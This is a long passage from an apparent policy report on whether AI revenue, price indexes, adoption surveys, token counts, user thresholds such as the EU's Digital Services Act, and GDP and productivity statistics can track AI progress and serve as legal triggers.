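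It's also possible that ECI overstated the improvement and the revenue figure was the better guide. When Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Customers had little reason to spend more if the new model was better at benchmarks than at the work they wanted done. Two months is also a short test, and the new model was on sale for only part of that time. Still, the episode shows that one company's revenue can stay flat for two months while its models' benchmark scores rise, so a safety trigger that depended on one company's revenue growth could miss a real advance.

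### Price and quantity

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and by some measures the price of AI has been falling very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On average, the cost of a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost fell fastest when a level of performance was new, and about half as fast two years later.

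Since capability depends on cost, a model that does the same work for a thirteenth of the cost is more capable. But if its price also falls to a thirteenth, its developer's revenue will fall unless customers buy at least 13 times as much. OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. If its prices fell 13-fold that year, in line with Roodman and Bye's trend, it was selling about 39 times as much AI work by the end, measured at constant quality. If the trend continued, its customers were getting about 50 percent more work for the same $50 billion at the end of November than two months before.

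The growth in quantity implied by AI companies' revenue depends heavily on the price index. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examined 21,024 list prices for AI services and found that the price of any one model falls by only about 7 percent a year. Developers tend to price a better model about the same as the models it surpasses, so buyers get more capability for similar money. After adjusting for this, the paper estimates that prices fall by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 to 59 percent. With that index, OpenAI's tripled revenue implies that quantity grew fivefold instead of 39-fold.

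The two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, the right measure for a buyer who needs that score and will switch models to save money. Zhu averages over the models on sale, and many customers pay for the best model available even when a cheaper one would do. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't establish that it had fallen, although his data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result. The measured decline also depends on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

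Developers also cut prices for commercial reasons. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (August 2026) reported that cost-conscious customers were turning to Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and that this pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80 percent that summer.

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices. The objection is somewhat persuasive for OpenAI, which expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. But Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33 percent, so its revenue more than covers the direct cost of serving customers, and the losses come from other spending such as research. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. If investors became less patient, OpenAI might have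 to raise its prices, and its revenue could go up or down depending on how many customers left.

### Too few chips, and models that anyone can download

A company can't sell more AI than its computers can run. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company's revenue had closely followed its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. Annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Revenue per gigawatt barely changed, from $10 billion to about $10.5 billion, even though the models improved a great deal over that year.

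One explanation is that limited computing capacity held back OpenAI's sales, so its revenue mostly reflected how many chips it could get. Another is that OpenAI bought computing power to match the demand it expected. The figures fit both explanations, and both probably played a part, since Epoch AI writes that demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply. During a shortage, a developer can also move computers from serving customers to research. Its revenue growth would then slow just as it put more effort into building the next model.

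The opposite problem may come later. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to paying billions of dollars for computing power, while its customers can leave at any time. If demand weakened, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to cut prices to keep that computing power in use.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further weaken the link between revenue and capability because their developers may earn nothing from them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the AI Futures Project's formula applied to these totals, a tenfold difference in revenue would mean a gap of 15 points on ECI, or a year of progress. Yet the best Chinese models were only about four months behind on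 ECI in the summer of 2026. The forecasters suspect that ECI understates the true gap, and Chinese firms also charge less, so open release accounts for only part of the discrepancy. Even so, a Chinese developer would tend to cross a revenue threshold much later than an American one with an equally capable model.

Economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried about open models in general. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he argues that open models have less of an advantage than it seems because the newest commercial models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. That may protect the leading companies' revenue, but it doesn't help a regulator learn who has downloaded a capable model.

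### What Anthropic's accounts add

Until the autumn of 2026, almost all of these figures came from leaks and company statements. Epoch AI tells users of its database not to treat any single figure as completely reliable. On October 26, Anthropic published *Form S-1* (2026), the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public. It included results to September 30, so official figures can appear less than four weeks after a quarter ends. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, and must now publish accounts every quarter and have the annual ones audited.

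The accounts also offer a little evidence on whether revenue growth reflects progress or diffusion. According to Sacra's summary, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months, and together they provided $26.1 billion, or 74 percent, of Anthropic's revenue. Net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Growth on that scale can't come mainly from new customers. It could come from better models or from firms extending a tool they already liked from one team to the whole company, but the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

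Accounts also lag behind run rates. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September was about $35 billion, while its run rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July. In the AI Futures Project's formula, the difference is four points, or more than three months of progress. Using quarterly revenue would shorten this delay and give regulators a figure that investors can sue over if it's false. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, so nobody can yet build a combined series from accounts alone.

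Profit is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which about $94 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the notes were worth more because the company's shares had risen. Investors' growing confidence in Anthropic therefore made its reported loss much larger.

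### The $100 billion definition of AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once used profit to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. They needed a definition because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was due to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI when it had developed systems with the "capability" to generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion.

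A financial test made sense for this contract. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from delaying it, and they were more likely to agree about money than about intelligence. The figure also ensured that investors could expect their returns before Microsoft lost its access. But it came from those investors' contracts rather than from any analysis of what an AGI would be able to do. The test also referred to a system's capability to generate profits, which is a forecast that the two companies could have disagreed about for years. A test based on actual profits would have been far from met in late 2026, when OpenAI was losing more than $13 billion a quarter before financing costs, by Landymore's account.

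The companies replaced this arrangement in October 2025. Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed the declaration. They revised the terms again in April 2026, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, and these payments no longer depend on how capable OpenAI's technology becomes.

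## What do counts of users, firms and tokens show?

Unlike revenue, counts of use don't shrink when companies cut prices, and they can include people who pay nothing. Surveys count the people or firms that report using AI, while AI companies count active accounts and the tokens their models process. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.

### What people and firms report

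The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples 1.2 million American businesses. The bureau questions 200,000 of them every two weeks, so it reaches each firm every 12 weeks. Each firm counts once, whatever its size. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 25.0 percent of firms had used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier. The bureau publishes each result less than three weeks after the period it covers, which is very quick for an official statistic.

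The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and the answers could give some advance notice. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared these forecasts with actual use. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did. The forecasts were less accurate in 2023, when firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent and it grew by 14 percent.

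Other surveys ask workers about their use of AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three figures for August 2026, depending on how often people used AI at work. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption in the mid-to-high 30s, in percent, at the end of 2025.

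| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Firms, each counted once | Any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% (to November 1, 2026) |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job, no time limit | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Gallup | Employees aged 18 and over | At work, a few times a year or more | 53% (August 2026) |
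| Gallup | Same | At work, a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Gallup | Same | At work, daily | 16% |
| Hartley and co-authors' survey | Workers | Generative AI at work | Mid-to-high 30s (end of 2025) |
| Atlanta Fed's executive survey | Executives, weighted by their firms' employment | The firm uses AI | 78% (November 2025) |

Even the higher figures are compatible with AI doing a small part of the work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, reports that workers used AI during 6.3 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026 and estimated that it saved them 2.2 percent of hours. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment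 or productivity over the previous three years.

Adoption, like revenue, can rise without any improvement in the models. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they did with AI. The task explained only about 11 percent of the variation in use. Adding the worker's identity raised this to 44 percent, so some people use AI for much of what they do while others in similar jobs hardly use it. People who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. The researchers suspect that people learn to use AI on one task and then apply the skill to others, though early users may have been keener from the start.

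### Why the surveys disagree

In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) tried to explain why one survey found 18 percent adoption in late 2025 and another found 78 percent. He thinks the main reason is that the surveys use different units. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they are the heaviest users of AI. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by employment, so its 78 percent figure approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI, including workers who never use it themselves.

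Weighting can't explain most of the gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the bureau's answers by employment and got 32 percent, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points. The rest probably comes from how the questions were worded, which firms were chosen and who answered. Senior executives may know more about AI use across a company, but Allen points out that they may also feel pressure to report it. In the Census survey, 10 to 11 percent of respondents said they did not know.

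The Census Bureau has changed the wording of its question on AI use twice, with a large effect on the measured rate. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The new question asked about use in any business function. According to EIG, a Washington think tank, the national rate rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in November. Under the old wording, it had risen by only 3.9 points in the previous year. If a law had set a threshold at 15 percent of firms, the change in wording would have triggered it.

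The second change came on October 19, 2026, when the bureau, because of an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) documents all three versions of the wording. The measured rate fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording, then rose to 25.0 percent. *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that 13.9 percent of firms now did not know whether they used AI, although nobody has established that the new name confused them.

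Survey counts also depend on the recall period. Gallup's 53 percent includes someone who used a chatbot three times last spring, who would probably answer no to a question about the last two weeks. Growth in frequent use can also differ widely depending on who is surveyed. Between February and August 2026, Gallup's share of employees using AI daily at work rose from 13 to 16 percent. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of all adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 to 19 percent between March and August. Both could be right if most of the growth happened outside work.

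The surveys sometimes disagree even about whether AI use is rising or falling. In the summer of 2025, use seemed to fall from about 14 to 12 percent among firms with at least 250 employees in the Census series. Over roughly the same months, the share of workers using AI rose from 35.1 to 37.4 percent in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey. Firms of that size provide only about 440 of the 20,000 replies to each Census survey, so a two-point fall in one survey amounts to about nine firms. The chart that drew attention to the fall averaged six surveys, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The decline in Hartley and his co-authors' series is harder to explain. They measured adoption at 43.2 percent in the spring of 2025, well above their figure for the end of the year, while Bick, Blandin and Deming found a steady increase.

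Even in a steady series, a change over a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey reaches about 3,500 workers each time. With a simple random sample of that size, chance alone could move the figure by about 2.3 points between quarters, which is more than the latest rise of 1.8 points.

### What the companies' own records show

AI companies count users from their own records rather than from people's memories. They usually count an account as active if someone has used it at least once in the past week or month. By this measure, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025. But a person who asks for one recipe counts as much as one who works with the model all day, and someone with separate work and personal accounts counts twice.

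The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people use Claude. Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and has Claude match each one to the closest task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A request to fix a program might match a task that software developers do. Claude also labels how the person worked with it. Automation means the user handed over the task, perhaps returning only to report an error. Augmentation means the user refined drafts with Claude, asked it to explain something or had it check their work.

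Automation made up 43 percent of conversations in Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, and 49 percent in September's. It fell to 45 percent in the January 2026 report, although Claude had not become worse at working alone. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to collaborate with Claude. Customers also differ by product. In the September report, Anthropic classed 77 percent of use as automation among businesses that connected their own software to Claude. In the March 2026 report, personal conversations had grown from 35 to 42 percent of use in the Claude app in three months, so the mix of tasks can change simply because different people sign up.

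OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT classed 73 percent of messages in June 2025 as unrelated to work and only about 4 percent as programming, whereas computing and mathematical tasks made up 37 percent of conversations in Anthropic's first report. The companies' models had broadly similar abilities, but Anthropic had attracted far more programmers. OpenAI's study also left out users on business plans, and it classified single messages while Anthropic classified whole conversations.

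Bick and colleagues compared how AI use was divided among tasks in their own survey and in records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The correlation between any two of the four sources was at most 0.4. They attribute much of the disagreement to the classifiers that sort messages into tasks. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET assigns to occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. When a lawyer drafting a contract asks for help with one paragraph, the classifier receives only that paragraph and may label the work as editing.

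A perfect classifier would still not reveal how many people use AI for a task. In Bick and colleagues' framework, the number of chats about a task is

chats = amount of the task done × share of it done with AI × chats needed each time.

Suppose people do two tasks equally often. They use AI 60 percent of the time for the first task, which takes one message, and 20 percent of the time for the second, which takes six. The second task produces twice as many messages, even though people use AI for it a third as often.

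Companies publish these records voluntarily, which is another weakness of using them as indicators. Bick and colleagues left out Google's Gemini because its task-level data were not public. A company could also stop publishing, or change its classifier, just when a policy came to depend on the results.

### Why tokens can multiply faster than work

Companies count tokens because they charge business customers by the token and need to plan their computing capacity. The total includes both the text a model reads and the text it writes. It can also include a lot of text that no person sees. For example, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a coding agent may reread the same files at each step of a task.

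Suppose that a firm sends 1,000 questions a day to a chatbot, switches to a reasoning model, and later switches again to a more efficient one:

| Model | Tokens per question | Tokens per day | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers directly | 500 | 0.5 million | 800 |
| Reasoning model | 5,000 | 5 million | 900 |
| More efficient reasoning model | 2,000 | 2 million | 950 |

The first switch increases tokens tenfold and correct answers by 12.5 percent. The second reduces tokens by 60 percent even though the model is better. The extra answers may be worth a lot if they are the hardest ones, but the token count doesn't measure their value or difficulty. Tokens also aren't a fixed unit, since different models split the same text into different numbers of them.

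Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, makes a similar criticism of an OpenAI study that used tokens to measure the spread of its coding agent, Codex. Agents use more tokens per request, so growth in tokens doesn't show that people finished more work. The study's counts of users are more informative. In the previous month, 98 percent of OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, compared with 17 percent of users in other organisations and 1 percent of individual users. OpenAI's staff have unlimited tokens and colleagues who can teach them, so the gap reflects their working conditions more than what Codex can do.

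### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act has a user threshold that has already been litigated. The Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, pay for annual audits and contribute to the cost of supervision. Each company counts its own users and publishes a six-month average twice a year. A person counts as an active user of a platform just by seeing content on it, but has to enter a query to count as a user of a search engine.

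Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed its count. More than 83 million people a month used its site, where it sells its own stock alongside that of other merchants. The act covers only content that others supply, so Zalando estimated its users from those merchants' share of sales, which gave about 30 million. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count all the site's users, because Zalando couldn't tell which of them had seen the other merchants' listings. Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that large online shops don't pose the kind of risk the act is meant to address, and lost in November.

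Meta and TikTok won a case against the Commission over their supervisory fees, which depend on user numbers. The court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions instead of first adopting it as a general rule. The court left the fees in place temporarily so that the Commission could fix the procedure. A law that relies on a count therefore needs its counting method to be set out in a binding general rule.

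It was unclear which ChatGPT users to count. OpenAI publishes a figure only for ChatGPT's search feature, the part that most resembles a search engine. The feature averaged 11.2 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. Between the last two reports, the count rose from just below the threshold to more than two and a half times the threshold. Part of the growth came from OpenAI opening search to free users in December 2024 and to people without an account in February 2025.

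In early 2026, months after OpenAI published the last of these figures, the Commission was still deciding whether to designate ChatGPT. The duties begin four months after designation, so even if the Commission had decided immediately, in October 2025, they would not have applied until February. That delay is tolerable for a law about reach, because a service's influence on public debate grows with its audience, but it would be far too slow for a safety trigger.

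### Brookings's proposed index

Surveys cover a representative sample but measure the amount of AI use poorly, while company records measure it well for an unrepresentative sample. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes combining the two in a Generative AI Intensity Index. AI providers would report the volume of use in "Normalized Token Equivalents", a common unit for different kinds of model, including image generators. They would break the figures down by the customer's industry and region and remove identifying details. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the rules for measurement and privacy. Surveys such as Gallup's and the Census Bureau's would supply the share of workers and firms using AI, and statisticians would update the index as new data arrived.

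Brookings hopes the index could give early warning of changes in the labour market. A surge of AI use in legal services, for example, might prompt a state to prepare retraining before law firms cut jobs. For relief triggers, this would be better than waiting for unemployment to rise, provided that heavy use comes before job losses.

Even with a normalised unit, token counts would rise when models reason for longer. If every firm in an industry switched from the chatbot to the reasoning model in the example above, the count would still increase tenfold after conversion at a fixed rate. Publishing the number of requests or completed tasks alongside the token count would help. Providers also can't meter an open-weight model that a firm runs on its own computers, and they may know only the software company that pays them, not the hospital or law firm that uses its product.

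In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag suggests that the large AI companies standardise their usage data and share them with statistical agencies, which already hold confidential records on American businesses. The agencies could then compare heavy and light users of AI within the same industry to see whether the heavy users were producing more per worker or hiring fewer people.

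## Why can GDP and productivity figures miss the effects of AI?

Even with good data on who uses AI, statisticians can't tell whether heavy users produce more unless they can measure production. They observe spending directly, but estimating output and productivity from it takes several more steps, and AI can cause errors at each one.

### From spending to productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. A product is final if a household, a government or a foreign customer buys it, or if a firm buys it as an investment. The flour that a bakery buys doesn't count separately, because the price of the bread already includes its cost. Statisticians add up final spending and subtract imports, because other countries produced them.

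This total rises with prices even when nobody produces more. To find real output, statisticians divide spending on each product by a price index, called the deflator, and then combine the results, weighting each product by its share of spending. If spending on haircuts rises by 5 percent and haircuts cost 3 percent more, real output of haircuts has risen by about 2 percent. If the index wrongly showed a 4 percent price rise, measured real growth would be about one percentage point too low.

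Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. Statisticians calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as what is left over:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth).

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, and capital receives 40 percent of income. TFP growth is then 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8 percent. Because TFP is a remainder, any error in measuring output, capital or hours ends up in it. The detailed figures also arrive late. In April, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA (2026), released industry accounts that end in 2024.

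### A legal document at a tenth of the price

Suppose law firms sell households 1,000 wills a year at $1,000 each, and each takes five hours of work. AI then cuts the work to half an hour and the price to $100, and households buy 2,000 a year.

| | Before AI | With AI, deflator records the fall | With AI, deflator doesn't record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
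| Price index | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Real output, at the old price | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Hours worked | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real output per hour | $200 | $2,000 | $200 |

If the deflator records the fall in price, output doubles and productivity rises tenfold. If it doesn't, output appears to fall by 80 percent and productivity to stay the same, even though lawyers wrote twice as many wills in a fifth of the time.

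A deflator can easily miss a fall in price. Statistical agencies usually follow the price of the same item from the same seller. If established law firms keep charging $1,000 for a will and their clients move to an online service that charges $100, the agency may treat the cheaper will as a different product and add it to the index without recording any fall. The Boskin Commission (1996), which the US Senate Finance Committee appointed to examine the consumer price index (CPI), described the same problem with shoppers who moved to discount stores. An agency that tracks lawyers' hourly rates would also record no change, since AI reduces the hours and not the rate.

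Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that AI can reduce measured output while making people better off. One of their examples is a law firm that drafts contracts in minutes and bills less for them. But with a correct deflator, real output of contracts wouldn't fall. The measurement problem is harder to fix in their other example, a patient who consults a chatbot instead of visiting a clinic, because there is no longer a sale to deflate.

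The error largely cancels out of GDP when other firms buy the documents. An industry's contribution to GDP, its value added, is its output minus the inputs it buys. If a manufacturer buys 2,000 contracts at the new price, a deflator that doesn't record the lower price understates the law firms' real output by $1.8 million. It also understates the manufacturer's real inputs by the same amount, and therefore overstates its value added by that amount. The national total is right, but the gain from AI appears in manufacturing instead of law.

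Much of what AI companies sell is an input of this kind. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with steam power. They argue that tables of what each industry bought and sold would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the factory system that connected them. They add that official classifications are still too coarse to separate AI from other purchases.

### Better products at the same price

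A deflator should treat an improvement in quality as a fall in price. If a $20 subscription does twice as much as it did last year, its price for the same quality has halved. Statisticians can make this adjustment for cars, whose features they can list and value. The adjustment is harder for AI services, because they change every few months and developers often add them to existing products such as Microsoft Office. Coyle and Poquiz found virtually no official work on measuring such improvements in services.

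New products cause a related error when agencies are slow to add them to the index. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) report in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* that video recorders and mobile phones entered the CPI about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by around 80 percent. At the 13-fold yearly decline that Roodman and Bye found for AI, a price would fall that far in less than eight months.

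The Boskin Commission estimated that these and other errors made the CPI rise 1.1 percentage points a year too fast, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Statisticians use parts of the CPI to calculate real GDP, so some of the error made measured growth too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then improved its methods, making seven changes by June 1999, according to *Consumer Price Index*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

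Statistical agencies are still working on how to measure software prices. In its September 2026 update, BEA (2026) planned to combine the CPI for computer software and accessories, which it had used alone, with producer prices for game software and for hosting and related services. The combined measure covers more of what people buy online, but none of its three parts is a price index for AI models.

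Public services have no market price, so statisticians often value them by what they cost to provide. If AI lets a benefits office handle twice as many claims with the same staff, the office's measured output may not change. If the office then cuts its staff, its measured output falls.

### How much growth could be missing?

Economists had a similar argument about smartphones and social networks after American labour productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–2015. Some suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits of new technology. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that without the slowdown, American GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. Mismeasurement could explain the whole slowdown only if the statistics missed benefits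 worth that much.

Syverson tested in four ways whether mismeasurement explains the productivity slowdown. The slowdown happened in dozens of countries, but it was no larger in those that made or used more digital technology. The highest estimate of what people gained from the internet was less than a third of the missing output. If the missing output had come from the digital industries, their labour productivity would have had to rise by 363 percent in 11 years. Measured national income did exceed measured GDP, as it might if firms were paying workers to make free products, but the gap opened in 1998, before the slowdown, and came from high profits rather than wages. Syverson (2017) made the same case in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

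The digital industries were also too small to explain the missing output. Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016) points out that they produced about 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004, while the missing output was about 15 percent.

Byrne and colleagues examined the price indexes and found large errors, but the errors were no worse after 2004. Correcting them made the slowdown slightly larger, because the United States had made more of its own computers before 2004, and unrecorded improvements in them had hidden more American output then. This matters for triggers because a constant error doesn't hide an acceleration. If official growth is always half a point too low, a legislature can set its threshold half a point lower. But an error that grows as AI spreads could hide an acceleration.

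A similar calculation gives an upper limit for AI services. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $105 billion was about a thousandth of world output. Suppose the price of AI falls 13-fold in a year and no deflator records any of it. Statisticians then miss a factor of 13 in the growth of the quantity sold. If they keep the weights up to date as prices fall, the growth missing from the world total is AI's share of output times the natural logarithm of that factor:

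0.001 × ln 13 ≈ 0.0026,

or about a quarter of a percentage point. This assumes that every purchase is final. In practice firms buy much of the AI, and those errors mostly cancel out, as they did with the contracts. If prices fall by only 40 percent a year, as Zhu estimated, the limit is 0.05 points.

The limit is higher for the United States because both companies are American and their exports count as final sales. Their revenue is roughly a third of a percent of American GDP, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.8 points. The limit would triple if AI's share of output tripled.

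Industries that use AI could cause larger errors in measured growth than AI companies could, because they make up much more of the economy. Suppose services that AI helps to produce account for 10 percent of final spending, and their deflators rise 5 percentage points a year too fast. Measured growth would then be half a point a year too low, about twice the worldwide limit for AI services. The small revenue of AI companies doesn't rule out such an error.

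### Chips from abroad

When an American company buys $10 billion of imported chips for a data centre, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so the purchase itself leaves GDP unchanged. An error in the chips' price also cancels out if it affects investment and imports equally. Byrne and colleagues found that official indexes substantially understated the fall in microprocessor prices, but that this hardly affected GDP because American exports and imports of chips were roughly in balance.

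Total factor productivity (TFP) is more vulnerable to mismeasured quality. If a data centre's new chips are twice as good but the price index doesn't reflect the improvement, statisticians underestimate how much capital the data centre has. The extra output then looks like greater efficiency when it came from better equipment.

Understating only imports makes GDP too high. If an agency adjusts investment prices for better chips but doesn't adjust import prices, it adds the improvement to American investment without subtracting the imported part. Something similar happened when buyers switched to cheaper foreign suppliers. Byrne and colleagues estimate that the statistics understated import growth, which raised measured GDP growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2004.

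### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt AI spend heavily on retraining staff and redesigning procedures and, according to Brookings, on building prompt libraries and their own tests for models. This spending doesn't appear among their assets, and national accounts mostly treat it as a running cost, although it can bring returns for years, as spending on a machine does.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how uncounted investment distorts productivity figures. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and moves 10 of them to reorganise its work around AI. It sells 10 percent less with the same hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though those 10 people are building something valuable. When they return to their old jobs, the new procedures let the firm produce 20 percent more than it originally did. Measured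 productivity rises from 90 to 120 percent of its original level, a jump of a third, but some of that is the return on the earlier investment.

For the whole economy, the gap between true and measured TFP growth is

error = *m* × *s* × (*g*ᵢ − *g*ₖ).

Here *m* is the unrecorded investment that accompanies each recorded dollar, and *s* is recorded investment as a share of output. The last two terms are the growth rates of investment in the new technology and of the stock already in place. With invented figures, the error changes as follows:

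| Stage | *m* | *s* | Investment growth | Growth of the stock | Error in measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | 2 | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.6 points too low |
| Payoff | 2 | 2% | 5% | 15% | 0.4 points too high |
| Steady growth | 2 | 2% | 4% | 4% | None |

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated *m* by comparing companies' stock market value with their recorded assets. Each recorded dollar of research and development was associated with about $2 to $3 of market value. For computers, they used an older estimate of about $12, with a standard error of $4. Research and development spending has grown steadily for decades, so the errors it causes nearly cancel out. Software causes the largest errors because investment in it has grown so quickly.

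In a later revision of the working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that true total factor productivity (TFP) was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. These estimates imply that official figures understated TFP growth by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The 15.9 percent figure also appears in the published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The revision found that AI's own effect was small but growing.

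The method assumes that investors value companies correctly. If investors are too optimistic about AI, the method counts the resulting overvaluation as hidden investment. That makes it risky to use during an AI boom, when share prices may rise far ahead of any useful reorganisation.

Weak productivity figures could mean either that firms are still reorganising to use AI or that AI has little to offer them. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, an evidence review from the International Center for Law & Economics, concludes that research hasn't yet settled which. It cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. An effect that small would be hard to detect even with much better statistics.

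### Free chatbots and unpaid work

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. Coyle and Poquiz compare the 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid plan with its roughly 400 million weekly users in 2025. The national accounts don't record free use as household consumption, however much people value it.

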